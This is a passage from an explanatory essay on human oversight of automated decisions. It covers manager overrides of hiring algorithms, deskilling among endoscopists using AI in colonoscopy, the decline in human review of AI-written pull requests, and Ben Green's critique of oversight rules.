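Employers also don't learn how rejected applicants would have performed. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that had introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs. An algorithm rated applicants green, yellow or red, from best to worst, and managers could hire whom they liked. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired one applicant while a better-rated one went unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made.

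The main measure of success was how long workers stayed. Turnover was expensive for these firms because the median worker left after 99 days and spent the first weeks in paid training. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Each one-standard-deviation increase in the exception rate was associated with 6% to 7% less time in the job, even among managers at the same location with similar applicants.

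Managers might have had good reasons for their exceptions that were missing from the colour ratings. To test this, Hoffman and colleagues looked at better-rated applicants whom a manager had passed over but who got a job there in a later month. Greens passed over for reds stayed about 14% longer than those reds, and yellows passed over for reds stayed about 12% longer. Greens passed over for yellows stayed about 4% longer than those yellows, but that estimate was too noisy to mean much. Managers also didn't seem to be accepting shorter stays in return for faster work, because exceptions did not go with higher output per hour in the firms that recorded it.

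The records don't include job offers, so if a green applicant turned down an offer and the manager then hired a yellow one, the data wrongly show an exception. The pattern held when the researchers looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as hires, where such errors should be less common, but some false exceptions probably remain.

The studies held judges and managers to a different standard than the child welfare call workers, so their results don't necessarily conflict. The call workers had to improve on a score calculated from incorrect data, and they had the correct data in their files. The judges and managers had to improve on a working statistical forecast, which is much harder because no document shows that a forecast is wrong. If someone compared the call workers' decisions with a correctly working score, as Angelova and colleagues did for judges, many of the workers'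 overrides might look unwise too.

### Doctors' own detection after AI arrives

The call workers could correct the score because they knew how to do the job without it. If using AI weakens that ability, human review becomes less reliable over time. People who raise this concern usually cite a study of colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined records from four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to mark suspected growths on the screen. After its introduction, the AI was on or off depending on the date of the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous,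 in 28.4% of these examinations before and 22.4% after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) then followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so only the changes within each row of the table are comparable.

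| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian doctors showed no significant loss of skill. For all 13 doctors together, the odds of finding a polyp were 5% lower after the AI than before it, with a margin of error from 18% lower to 11% higher. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 30%. A fall that large is unlikely among the Norwegian doctors, at least for polyp detection. Neither figure accounts for differences between patients.

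The fall in detection in Poland may have had another cause. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. Budzyń and colleagues got almost the same result after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but the new patients may have differed in other ways. Detection with the AI was also lower than unaided detection had been before the AI was introduced, which would be expected if the later patients had fewer adenomas, though that difference was not significant.

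Both results could be right. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, and may have searched less carefully on the days without it. The Norwegians worked without it for a whole phase and may have readjusted. Neither study had a comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and neither lasted long enough to show what happens to people who train with AI from the beginning.

### Programmers who approved twice as much code

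Software firms keep unusually complete records of review. A programmer submits each change as a pull request, and a colleague can comment on it, approve it or send it back. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told them to double their output with AI. By April 2026 the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

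The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The table shows how review changed.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |

By these figures, roughly nine times as many pull requests as before went without any human review. The number of pull requests that received a written comment from a person also rose, by about two-thirds. Each month, the typical reviewer commented on about as many changes as before but silently approved twice as many. A reviewer who silently approved a change may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, or may never have opened it.

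The share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems right, because if reviewers had been letting through a lot of obviously broken code, developers would have had to undo it.

But a change is reverted only if someone notices the problem, traces it to that change and decides that undoing it is the best remedy. Silent defects like those in the coding experiment, where a billing program ignored refunds, could remain for months. Developers may also repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, while all pull requests per developer grew 1.8-fold, and the records don't show whether the fixes repaired old code or new AI code. In the two weeks after one of their AI-written changes, developers were no more likely to submit a bug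 fix than a new feature, which is mildly reassuring.

Reviewers did not seem to trust AI code more than human code. Changes labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same developer in the same month, and received about 9% more comments, after adjusting for size. Code got less review on average because there was much more of it to review.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives figures for 224 organisations working on AI. The rate of human review stayed at about 80% for pull requests with no trace of AI, and was typically eight percentage points lower for pull requests with such a trace. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for the rest. Larger changes and automated reviewers could explain some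 of this decline, so the decline alone doesn't show that people miss more errors.

### Whether oversight rules protect faulty systems

In 2022 Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Such rules permit an agency to use a risky algorithm as long as a person can overrule it. If people can't reliably tell when to overrule it, the rule provides false reassurance and makes a faulty system seem legitimate. When something goes wrong, the official who approved the result gets blamed instead of the people who built or bought the system. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that their form of oversight works, before adopting the algorithm.

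Spatola similarly warns that oversight can become "procedural theater" when officials lack the time or incentive to question a system. The EU's oversight duty, which sets no standard for how many errors people catch, is open to the same objection.

The bail study supports Green's premise that the right to overrule an algorithm doesn't ensure that people overrule it well. Albright's finding also raises the possibility that nobody will feel responsible for the decision if the recommendation protects the judge from blame and the judge's signature protects the algorithm.

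Removing the human reviewer could make decisions worse. Had Allegheny County let its tool decide alone, the false zeros would have determined which families it investigated. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn against full automation for this reason. The bail study also found that a minority of judges improved on the algorithm, so banning all overrides would prevent some good decisions.

These replies show that human review can be valuable, but Green objects to assuming, without testing, that it works. His claim that oversight rules encourage agencies to adopt bad systems is harder to assess, because none of these records compares what agencies adopt with and without such rules. Without a rule, an agency might still buy the same faulty system and have nobody in a position to stop it.

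In the Allegheny case, workers made better decisions than the faulty scores alone would have produced, but they seem not to have realised that the scores had a common fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have discovered it if the screen had shown the information behind each score. A worker who corrects one family's score can protect that family while the system goes on producing the same error for others, so an agency also needs someone to check the system as a whole.
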